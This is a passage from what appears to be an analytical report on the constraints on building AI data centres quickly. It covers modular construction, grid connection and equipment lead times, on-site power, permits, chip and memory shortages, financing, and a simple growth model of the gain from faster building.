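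Satellite records provide a check independent of vendors and Amazon. By Epoch AI's dates, Abilene opened about 16 months after construction started, which is within the 12 to 18 months that SemiAnalysis gives for modular building. Its electrical contractor built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site. But no developer built a similar campus nearby by conventional methods at the same time, so the record supports the modular build time better than it supports the 36% saving.

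### Compass, QTS and Meta

The operator Compass has used prefabrication for longer than most of its competitors. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that 70 to 85% of each Compass building is made in a factory or casting yard, and that crews put up the frame and roof in 18 to 21 days. A conventional shell, which also includes the walls, takes two and a half to four and a half months. Compass uses the same parts on campuses in Texas and Arizona, which lets it order in bulk.

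QTS first used factory-built units for its power equipment. Each unit combines 1.5 MW of battery-backed supply and switchgear with a generator, and the company adds as many as a hall needs. It later extended the approach to cooling and now to parts of the building, with a design based on repeatable 60 MW halls. Two large AI companies have adopted its fastest design. QTS also shortens its schedule by stocking equipment before it has a tenant, so the speed of its projects doesn't show how much prefabrication alone contributes.

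Meta's fabric halls in Ohio are the extreme example of a quickly built shell. Each has an aluminium frame, a weatherproof membrane and about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square metres) of floor. Eight were standing by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced them, whereas the first five permanent buildings on the campus took two to three years. The membrane will not last as long as steel or concrete. It also does not speed up the power supply, cooling or testing, and several finished halls have since stood without electricity.

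### Automating the design

A field crew can change some details during construction, but a factory needs a complete design before it starts. Engineers first choose equipment to supply the electrical load. They then calculate how much current would flow in a short circuit, which breakers should open first and how much energy an arc flash could release near a worker. These studies cover the whole path from the utility connection to the racks, so engineers can't finish them for one module alone.

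Design software such as Aran's, which connects to the programs that engineers already use, can cut this work from more than two months to hours plus a review. Two months is about 6% of a conventional project, including the time for permits. The time saved may matter more if it lets the developer order transformers and switchgear two months earlier, since these can take over a year to arrive.

Automated design software works best on familiar designs. Engineers have good templates for the usual 415- and 480-volt alternating current, but few for the 800-volt direct current that the industry is now adopting. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* says that cooling is also changing quickly, which makes it harder for developers to decide what to install. A developer who commits early to one design risks buying modules that don't suit the next chips.

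Reference designs let many projects share the same engineering work. Nvidia publishes one called DSX, which covers the computers, power, cooling and building. An operator can test the layout, power supply and temperatures in a simulated copy of the facility, known as a digital twin, before construction. Vertiv (2026) has added a digital twin of its overhead power and cooling system, so engineers can check how the parts fit together without passing documents between teams. Avoiding custom work can also save time, since changing a module can add roughly eight weeks. *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026) reports that Nvidia also introduced a prefabricated product in October, DSX POD, which Nvidia says reduces deployment from months to weeks. Like the other vendor claims, this covers only deployment, not the whole build.

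Once the design is finished, the factory needs drawings that show how to build each module, the site crew needs drawings that show how to place and connect the modules, and officials need proof that the design meets the building code. Software can generate all three from one design model. Current AI agents could probably draft most of the accompanying documents and correct them when the design changes, though an engineer would still have to sign them.

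How much time this saves depends on which steps are holding up the others. The operator EdgeConneX estimates that, with a common design, permit drawings can be 30 to 60% complete before engineers have finished adapting the design to the site. Each month that agents cut from permit preparation would shorten a modular project of 24 to 30 months by about 4%, but agents cannot make officials review the documents faster. In procurement, an agent could compare suppliers, find a free production slot and place an order on the day the design is ready, but the equipment would still take months to make. Agents that schedule the work could reassign crews within minutes when a delivery is late. That should reduce idle time, although contractors have published little evidence of how much.

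### Waiting for modules and moving them

Vertiv's modular products take more than 12 months to arrive, but in the reconstructed schedule the shell is ready for them seven months after groundbreaking. A developer would therefore have to order them at least five months before groundbreaking, usually while still waiting for permits. Large manufacturers also favour big projects when they allocate production, which pushes smaller developers towards contractors that assemble modules from other companies' equipment.

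Transport limits the size of a module. In the United States, a truck needs a special permit if it is more than 102 inches (2.6 metres) wide or weighs more than 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) in total. The weight limit leaves about 24 tons for the load. One 500 kW power module from Schneider weighs 50,000 pounds, roughly at that limit, and a 50 MW hall would need at least 100 of them. Loads more than about 16 feet (4.9 metres) wide usually need a review of every bridge on the route, which takes 7 to 21 days per state. Reviews in four states, done one after another, would take one to three months. Haulage costs only $6,000 to $7,000 per trailer for 500 miles.

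Developers have found ways around some of this. AWS designed the Houdini sections to ride on low trailers so that they fit under bridges, and Compass has a Schneider factory next to its campus at Red Oak, Texas. Vibration on the road can still damage equipment that passed its tests in the factory. The operator Aligned sent a 3 MW module from Utah to Omaha and back with sensors attached to measure the forces on it.

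Reliability is harder to judge. In a factory, more than 95% of inspection points are supposed to pass the first time, compared with 60 to 70% on site. But some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modules had been unreliable and had fallen short of the claims. Opening and repairing a module on site can take up all the time it saved. Neither side has published failure rates for installed modules, so the 36% saving is best read as applying to a project where the modules work.

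### Why commissioning stays on site

The industry divides commissioning into five levels, and a factory can complete only the first.

| Level | What technicians test | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each module on its own | Factory |
| 2 | Its condition and installation after delivery | Site |
| 3 | Starting up each piece of equipment and checking its controls | Mostly site |
| 4 | Each complete system, such as the cooling loop | Site |
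| 5 | All systems together, with simulated failures | Site |

The later tests depend on the site's own power sources. A factory test can show that a battery unit switches over correctly on a test supply, but not that it will support the load of a real hall while the generators start and the chillers restart. Some vendors say that commissioning can move off site, but the operators who spoke to SemiAnalysis called commissioning the biggest gap in modular construction.

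Commissioning could still be shortened. Some large operators check the control wiring and data points in the factory, then repeat part of that work after delivery. Crews can also test the first modules while later ones are still arriving, which leaves only the fifth level of commissioning for the end. A site's own batteries can act as the test load, so crews don't have to bring in rented equipment. If these methods cut commissioning from four and a half months to three, the shortest time in the SemiAnalysis range, a 14-month build would take 12.5 months.

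### How automated the factories are

Most module factories seem to be assembly lines staffed by people. Workers start with a steel base, then add and connect equipment at each station. The module must pass an inspection before it moves to the next station, and workers power up the whole unit at the end. Even without robots, productivity is higher than on a building site because the workers have the right tools, dry conditions and the same task every day.

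Low volumes make robots hard to justify. Compass has a deal with Siemens for up to 1,500 switchgear skids over five years, or about six a week. A car plant makes more than six vehicles an hour. Many factories also build to each customer's design. Comfort Systems, a contractor with more than 3.5 million square feet (325,000 square metres) of factory floor in Texas and North Carolina, assembles whatever equipment its customers specify, so a robot would need new instructions for each order.

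Even so, wiring is much easier to automate in a factory than on a building site. Each cabinet can arrive in the same position, with good light and no other trades in the way. A robot that terminates cable there would need to adapt less than one in a half-finished hall, and its makers could improve it over hundreds of identical connections. People would still have to join the modules on site, and the factory's customers would have to keep the same design long enough for the robot to pay for itself.

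## Power supply and permits: evidence from connection queues and equipment lead times

A hall built from factory modules can be ready about 14 months after groundbreaking, but its grid connection may take several years longer. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the construction of a data centre at 18 to 36 months and the grid operator's part of the work at 5 to 10 years. To open a site with that gap sooner, automation would have to shorten the wait for power, which is mostly paperwork and queuing for equipment.

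### From a request to live electricity

In the United States, a request for power goes through roughly these steps, as described in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026):

1. The developer asks the utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power at a certain place.
2. Engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new site added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them.
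3. If the developer accepts that cost, the engineers design the physical connection and price it too.
4. The developer signs a connection agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, which can include a substation and a high-voltage line.
6. Both sides test the connection and switch it on.

If the region is short of generating capacity, someone also has to build a power plant, which joins a similar queue of its own.

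The best records are for power plants. The median American plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. The median time from request to agreement was 34 months, so studies and negotiations took roughly 60% of the wait. Interconnection.fyi, a company that sells queue data, reports in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) that the median wait was 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025.

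Data centres' waits for a grid connection vary widely by place. Song and colleagues give ten years from planning to connection in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Virginia, five in Atlanta, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated, based on the locations of upcoming data centres, that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

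Many of the requests in the queue will never become projects. Developers often apply in several places for one data centre, or apply before they have a customer. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The state's record demand was about 85 GW. When a project withdraws, engineers may have to redo their studies of the projects behind it, because they had assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

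Grid operators are trying to clear weaker projects from their connection queues. Britain, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to build over those that applied first. American operators also study power plants in groups and charge larger deposits. This seems to be working, since plants that withdrew in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months in 2024. Progress may be slower for data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is still writing its rules for large computing loads, and Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, expect that work to continue beyond the end of 2027.

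### Paperwork, factories and construction

Grid operators do not publish how much of each wait is due to labour, manufacturing or administration, so the table assigns each wait to what appears to be its main cause.

| Wait | Length | Main cause | Automation that could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement | About 34 months for US power plants | Administration | Software for studies and applications |
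| New transmission line | 4–8 years | Permits, then construction | Software for applications, robots for some building work |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years | Factory capacity | More automated factories |
| High-voltage breaker | 1–5 years | Factory capacity | More automated factories |
| Large gas turbine | 5–7 years | Factory capacity | More automated factories |
| Small gas turbine | 18–24 months | Factory capacity | More automated factories |
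| Data-centre permits | 12–13 months | Legal review | Software for drafting |

Suppose the studies and agreement take 34 months, and the utility then orders a transformer that takes 36 months to arrive, for a total wait of 70 months. If software cut the studies and agreement to six months, the total would fall by 40%, to 42 months. The simulations already run on computers, and AI agents could probably prepare and check many more of them. But much of the 34 months is spent waiting for other developers to decide, and faster software would shorten that wait only if operators also set shorter deadlines.

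Construction labour matters most for power lines and substations. In a survey cited by Works in Progress, power plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to permit and build a line at four to eight years, but does not give separate figures for the two stages. A robot that strung cable faster would shorten only the last part of that time.

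### Why turbines and transformers take so long

Estimates of transformer lead times differ somewhat. Wood Mackenzie, which sells industry data, gives 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid (cited in Quartz, 2026). Ghosh and colleagues, one of whom works for the engineering firm Black & Veatch, give 36 to 52 months for a main substation transformer. Smaller equipment arrives much sooner. Outdoor medium-voltage breakers take four to six months, and engineers sometimes choose them because enclosed switchgear takes longer.

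Almost all of the wait for a gas turbine is for a place in the factory's schedule. Some small turbines take 18 to 24 months to arrive but only a day to a month to get ready to run. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, slightly more than 40% of the world total. World orders were therefore about 130 GW, more than two years of output for manufacturers that can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Orders rose 70% in a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Only around 10% of the American orders were clearly for plants serving data centres directly.

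Manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they remember a long period of weak orders. Siemens Energy plans to raise output from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030 without enlarging its factories, and GE Vernova from 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy's plan shows that better use of existing factories can add a lot of output. Robots might add more, but a company that fears a slump may not buy them. Large customers could reduce that fear by paying for several years of production in advance.

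### On-site gas

A data centre with its own power plant can open before the grid connection is ready. Ghosh and colleagues propose a plan in three stages. In the first 24 months, the developer installs small gas turbines and batteries that feed the buildings at medium voltage, so the site can run without a large transformer. The transformer and high-voltage breakers go in at about 36 months. This date is optimistic, since 36 months is the shortest transformer delivery time in their estimates. The grid connection follows at 48 to 60 months, and some turbines stay as backup.

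The main technical difficulty is reliability. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, but a single gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. In a simplified calculation where each turbine is available 95% of the time and turbines fail independently, a site using 50 MW turbines needs 20 running to supply 1 GW and 28 installed, or 1.4 GW, to reach 99.999%. A site using 300 MW turbines needs four running and nine installed, or 2.7 GW. This favours small turbines, even though they cost more per kilowatt. Spare turbines would not help if the gas pipeline failed.

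Computers also change their power use faster than turbines can adjust their output. In one case cited by the IEA, part of a data centre went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Batteries have to cover such jumps. Gas engines respond faster than turbines and come in units of 5 to 18 MW, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining six turbines with 20 engines to supply 340 MW. Fuel cells suit places with strict limits on noise and air pollution, but their supply is also limited. Bloom Energy, a leading maker, planned to reach only 2 GW of annual production capacity by 2026.

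On-site power is expensive but often worth the price. The IEA puts 50 MW turbines at $2,500 per kW. With 40% spare capacity, they would add $4.2–4.9 billion per GW of IT capacity, or 11–13% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole data centre. At 85% availability, the electricity costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. If the difference is $140 and the site runs at 70% of maximum load, the owner pays an extra $1.0–1.2 billion a year. Because the chips lose about $500 million in value a month, opening two to two and a half months earlier would cover the extra cost of a year of on-site power.

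The IEA used satellite images to track 63 planned on-site plants with a total capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity was still at the pre-construction stage, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. Structures were visible for 11%, and about 5% was complete or nearly complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough to power 9 to 20 GW of data centres after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is always faster than waiting for a grid connection, given the turbine backlog, permits and limited pipeline capacity.

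### Solar, batteries and flexible demand

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue. Battery systems take 9 to 15 months to arrive, and robots can already do some of the work of building solar farms. However, if panels produce 25% of their rated output on average, supplying a constant 1 GW would take at least 4 GW of panels, plus about 15 GWh of batteries for the night. The panels could cover close to 100 square kilometres. At $1,000 per kW for panels and $200 per kWh for batteries, the system would cost about $7 billion, twice as much as 1.4 GW of small turbines, though with no fuel to buy. It would still need backup for a run of cloudy winter days, so solar is more practical for saving gas than as the only supply.

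Flexible demand is much cheaper. Grid operators normally check whether the grid could serve a new site at full power in the busiest hour of the year, even though it has room to spare at most other times. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load, about 10% of its peak demand, if that load could be cut by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. They describe the 0.25% as a share of peak demand, but the result makes sense only as a share of the new users' annual consumption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* discusses a Duke University study with a similar conclusion, that the existing system could power very large additions of data centres.

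Leaving 1 GW of chips idle for 0.25% of the time would cost about $15 million a year in lost value. Batteries or backup generators could prevent this loss. In a test cited by Ghosh and colleagues, a cloud data centre cut its power use by 25% for three hours without breaking its service guarantees.

Flexibility therefore depends mainly on the grid's connection rules. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has introduced a programme that lets large users connect before it finishes the upgrades if they accept cuts to their supply at busy times. Texas has long done something similar for power plants, which partly explains why its queue moves faster. But 76 GW is a national total, and the lines near a particular site may be full for much more than 22 hours a year.

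Developers can also build where power is available and send the data there. Qu and colleagues modelled this for 149 countries, with constraints on energy, water, land and fibre-optic links. In the model, 10 to 15% of data centres were still waiting for a connection in 2030 if local grids expanded at the ordinary pace. Moving computing work to better sites, mainly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, brought more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. These places are probably less willing to host data centres than the model assumes. Song and colleagues list Canada and Denmark among the countries that have paused new applications. In Alberta, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

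### A model of power build-out in Texas

All these options assume that someone will invest in enough new supply. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model whether investors would do so in Texas. They start with 55 GW of ordinary demand, 8 GW of data-centre demand and a wholesale price of $30 per MWh. Ordinary demand grows by 3% a year and data-centre demand by 6 GW a year, both measured at the starting price. The actual price P then settles at the level where consumption equals supply:

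I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

I and X are ordinary and data-centre demand at $30, and S is generating capacity. F₁ and F₂ describe how much each group cuts back as the price rises:

F₁(P) = (1 − P/70) / (1 − 30/70)

F₂(P) = [(1 − P/150) / (1 − 30/150)]²

Ordinary customers stop buying at $70 and data centres at $150. If nobody builds new supply, the price doubles to about $60 within ten years. The equations give the following results for year six at different building rates.

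| Capacity added per year | Price after six years ($/MWh) | Revenue of all plants ($ million per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 3.2 |
| 3 GW | 42 | 3.4 |
| 6 GW | 35 | 3.4 |
| 9 GW | 27 | 3.2 |
| 12 GW | 20 | 2.6 |

Keeping the price at $30 would take about 7.8 GW of new supply a year. But total revenue is highest at 4 to 5 GW a year, because each new plant lowers the price that all the others receive. A company that owned every plant would build no more than that, even if construction cost nothing. A small competitor would keep building past that point, since most of the fall in price would hurt other companies.

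Crosier and colleagues then make the timing random. In their model, about 26 data centres arrive each year, averaging 225 MW, with a few very large ones, and an investor decides how hard to pursue new power plants without knowing when they will be finished. They conclude that uncertain demand, risky construction and falling prices may together discourage investors from building fast enough to keep prices stable. Robots that made power plants cheaper and quicker to build would reduce the construction risk, but investors would still face falling prices.

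The price forecasts are less convincing than the argument about incentives. Without new supply, the equations imply that ordinary customers would cut their use from 55 GW to about 23 GW by year ten, while data centres' use would grow from 8 GW to 40 GW. Most households pay a fixed rate and hardly notice wholesale prices, so they would not cut back nearly that much. The price would therefore have to rise well above $60. The model also leaves out transmission limits, power-plant failures and retirements. However, Texas has been adding a lot of solar and batteries. In March 2026, electricity futures there were priced at roughly the same level through to 2030, which suggests that traders expected supply to keep up.

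The evidence from PJM gives more support to the pessimistic view. PJM's forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for that year. Prices had already reached the regulatory cap in earlier auctions.

### Permits and local opposition

SemiAnalysis allows 12 to 13 months for permits, which is 40 to 50% of a modular project's total time. However, a developer can usually apply for permits while waiting for power. If a connection in Virginia takes seven years, eliminating the permit time would not make the data centre open any sooner. Permits matter most at sites that already have power, such as former factories and closed power stations, and at sites where the developer plans to generate it. On-site generation also requires extra approvals for air pollution and sometimes for a new pipeline.

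Software that drafts the applications cannot shorten a public comment period fixed by law or make a council vote in favour.

In a 2025 report, the AI company Anthropic, which needs more data centres itself, blamed "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes" for years of delay. To speed up projects, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to simplify environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 MW for AI, and to offer federal land for them. This helps where a project needs federal approval, but states, counties and cities make most zoning, building and water decisions, so the order leaves much of the 12 to 13 months unchanged.

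Local opposition can stop a project. The IEA cites a Data Center Watch count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At $38 billion per GW, that is about 2.6 GW of IT capacity. The capacity lost for good is smaller, because the count includes delayed projects. The count also covers only one quarter, more than a year ago. In 2026, Detroit's city council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and a nearby utility authority suspended the water supply to one data centre for 12 months.

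Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had gone further and paused applications for new connections when Song and colleagues wrote in 2026. The Dutch operator now gives priority to housing, hospitals, schools and defence. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 but has since invited applications for 200 MW. Ireland has also lifted its pause, but since December 2025 it has required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide generation on site or nearby.

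Faster construction could make opposition worse, because residents who see a campus go up within a year have less time to raise concerns about noise, water or electricity bills, as the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis showed. Developers can reduce the conflict by paying for grid upgrades themselves. Utilities or regulators in 24 American states have approved or proposed rules such as deposits, minimum bills and exit fees, which protect other customers if a data centre closes early or never opens.

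### Is power the main limit?

Many people in the industry think electricity is the main bottleneck for data centres. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Works in Progress agrees, but argues that America has enough power and has trouble delivering it. It proposes auctioning places in a faster connection queue so that the most valuable projects connect first.

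In a December 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. The costs of on-site gas support this view in the case of a single company, and data centres can also outbid other buyers for turbines.

On-site turbines could not supply the whole industry, though. The IEA expects companies to install about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, before counting cooling. With cooling and 40% spare capacity, running all of them on new on-site turbines would take 34 to 39 GW of turbines a year. That is 56 to 78% of what manufacturers can make now, and utilities around the world want those turbines too. Developers would therefore have to rely on the grid for most of the power, along with batteries, solar and agreements to cut their use when demand is high.

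The two sides also mean different things by a limit. A shortage of power can delay one site by years, as it has at Meta's Prometheus, without slowing total growth by nearly as much, because companies can put their chips somewhere else. They do not always manage this in time, as with Amazon's racks in storage. Power would clearly be the industry's main limit if idle hardware kept accumulating even though developers were paying for on-site plants and accepting flexible connections.

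## Chips, finance and the gain in compute from faster building

A finished data hall with power still needs chips, and someone has to pay for both. In late 2026 AI companies can mostly raise the money but cannot get all the chips they want. Chipmakers expect the shortage to last at least two more years, and while it lasts it will limit how much compute faster building can add.

### Chips, packaging and memory

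An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

The component that limits AI chip production keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory later in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These companies could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they were already buying nearly all the HBM, so any more had to come from new production lines.

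TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports capacity of over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce, which sells industry data, as putting the packaging shortfall at about 20% early in 2026 and 10% by the end of the year. Chips did not become easier to get, because by then memory was in short supply.

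The memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030 and has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has already allocated all its 2027 output of HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, the Russian outlet CNews reports. Customers have committed to over 75% of Micron's planned production for fiscal 2027, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. These companies benefit when buyers fear a shortage, but the contracts suggest that buyers believe the forecasts. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that there could be overcapacity later.

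Logic is now scarce too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of TSMC's two most advanced kinds of logic as well as packaging. The newsletter *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. At that rate, the 20 GW of servers a year that the IEA expects by 2030 would take 1.1 million logic wafers a year, about a third of the world's advanced supply for 2025 chips. AI companies could no longer get enough wafers just by outbidding a few phone makers.

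In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

### How long a new chip factory takes

Chipmakers can add capacity in about two years by putting new tools into an existing factory, or fab. The tools take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and get enough working chips from each wafer. A new fab takes four to five years by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC's C.C. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, gives two to three years for construction and another one to two to reach full output. Developing a new chip technology as well brings the total to five to seven years, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

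Robots could shorten only part of the time needed for a new fab. At the midpoints of Wei's ranges, a fab takes four years, including two and a half for construction. Halving the construction time would cut the total by 31% if the tools arrived in time. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by October 2026, but production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

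TSMC is responding mainly by building more fabs at once. It has around 20 in progress, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In October it kept its 2026 investment budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Some capacity will come sooner than usual lead times suggest. Wallstreetcn reports that an extra fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after it was announced.

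TSMC may have been optimistic when it said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By then its expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate, and Tom's Hardware reports that waits for some tools have since grown to eight months.

### Whether the money will run out

Anthropic is a good test of how much lenders will finance, because it announced a $50 billion building plan when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion in debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The data-centre loans come to $10.6 billion per GW, which covers most of the $12 billion per GW that Epoch AI estimates for buildings, land and utility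 works.

Much of this financing depends on backing from stronger companies. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, will cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt. This difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the lenders it covers are also repaid first.

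Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but the partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. That could require nearly $700 billion at the price of the first deal, and it is less clear that Broadcom could guarantee most of that.

The largest cloud companies are also starting to need outside money. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations is growing by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). But all five companies are profitable, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder reports.

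The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies borrow on worse terms than Amazon or Google, so capital may well be the main limit for them.

If money were the limit on compute, the savings from faster building would pay for less than 4% more of it. A modular hall saves about $1.1 billion per GW, or 3% of the $38 billion total. At the 7.75% interest that Lake Mariner's builders pay, finishing eight months sooner would save about another $0.3 billion on a $12 billion loan, if the project draws the loan evenly.

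### The argument from longer lead times

In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would soon slow because larger investments take longer to pay off. Investors do not want to risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they build something larger than before, see what it earns and then decide on the next step.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
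| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this evidence, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

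The delay is large because it accumulates. A simple reconstruction gives about the same date. It assumes the first 2.2-fold step takes a year. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each takes about four months longer than the one before. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps, or about 9.3 years, instead of the 5.3 years it would take if every step took one year.

The forecast is sensitive to the size of the increase, which Epoch AI says could plausibly be four months per tenfold step. In the same reconstruction, that would move the trillion-dollar date to early 2032. Epoch AI also says robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but calls this very speculative. It does not expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown.

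So far, growth has sped up instead. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Some lead times have also been shorter than expected. The 2025 newsletter gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI now projects that it will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2028.

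The argument could still turn out right later in the decade. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could grow by taking a larger share without waiting for new fabs. Anthropic did this when it rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

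Financial analysts do not expect anything like that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows hyperscalers' capital spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with flat spending the compute added each year would grow only 1.3-fold, compared with 2.7-fold in 2025. But such forecasts have been far too low before. According to The Next Web, the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

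### What a shorter build time does

Suppose that developers start projects at a rate that doubles every D months, and that each project takes T months. The capacity finished by month t is whatever they had started by month t − T:

capacity = K × 2^((t − T)/D)

where K sets the scale. If build time falls by Δ months, capacity at every later date is larger by a factor of

gain = 2^(Δ/D).

The growth rate stays the same because it depends only on D. Faster building brings the whole curve forward by Δ months, once.

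Fully modular construction takes about 14 months instead of 22, so Δ is 8 months. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. If the whole industry grew at that rate, the gain would be a factor of 2^(8/10), or about 1.7. In the table, every developer is assumed to switch to the faster method in month 0, when capacity is 100.

| Months after the switch | Capacity with old method | Capacity with faster method | Ratio |
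|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 264 | 264 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 348 | 495 | 1.4 |
| 22 | 459 | 800 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 919 | 1,600 | 1.7 |

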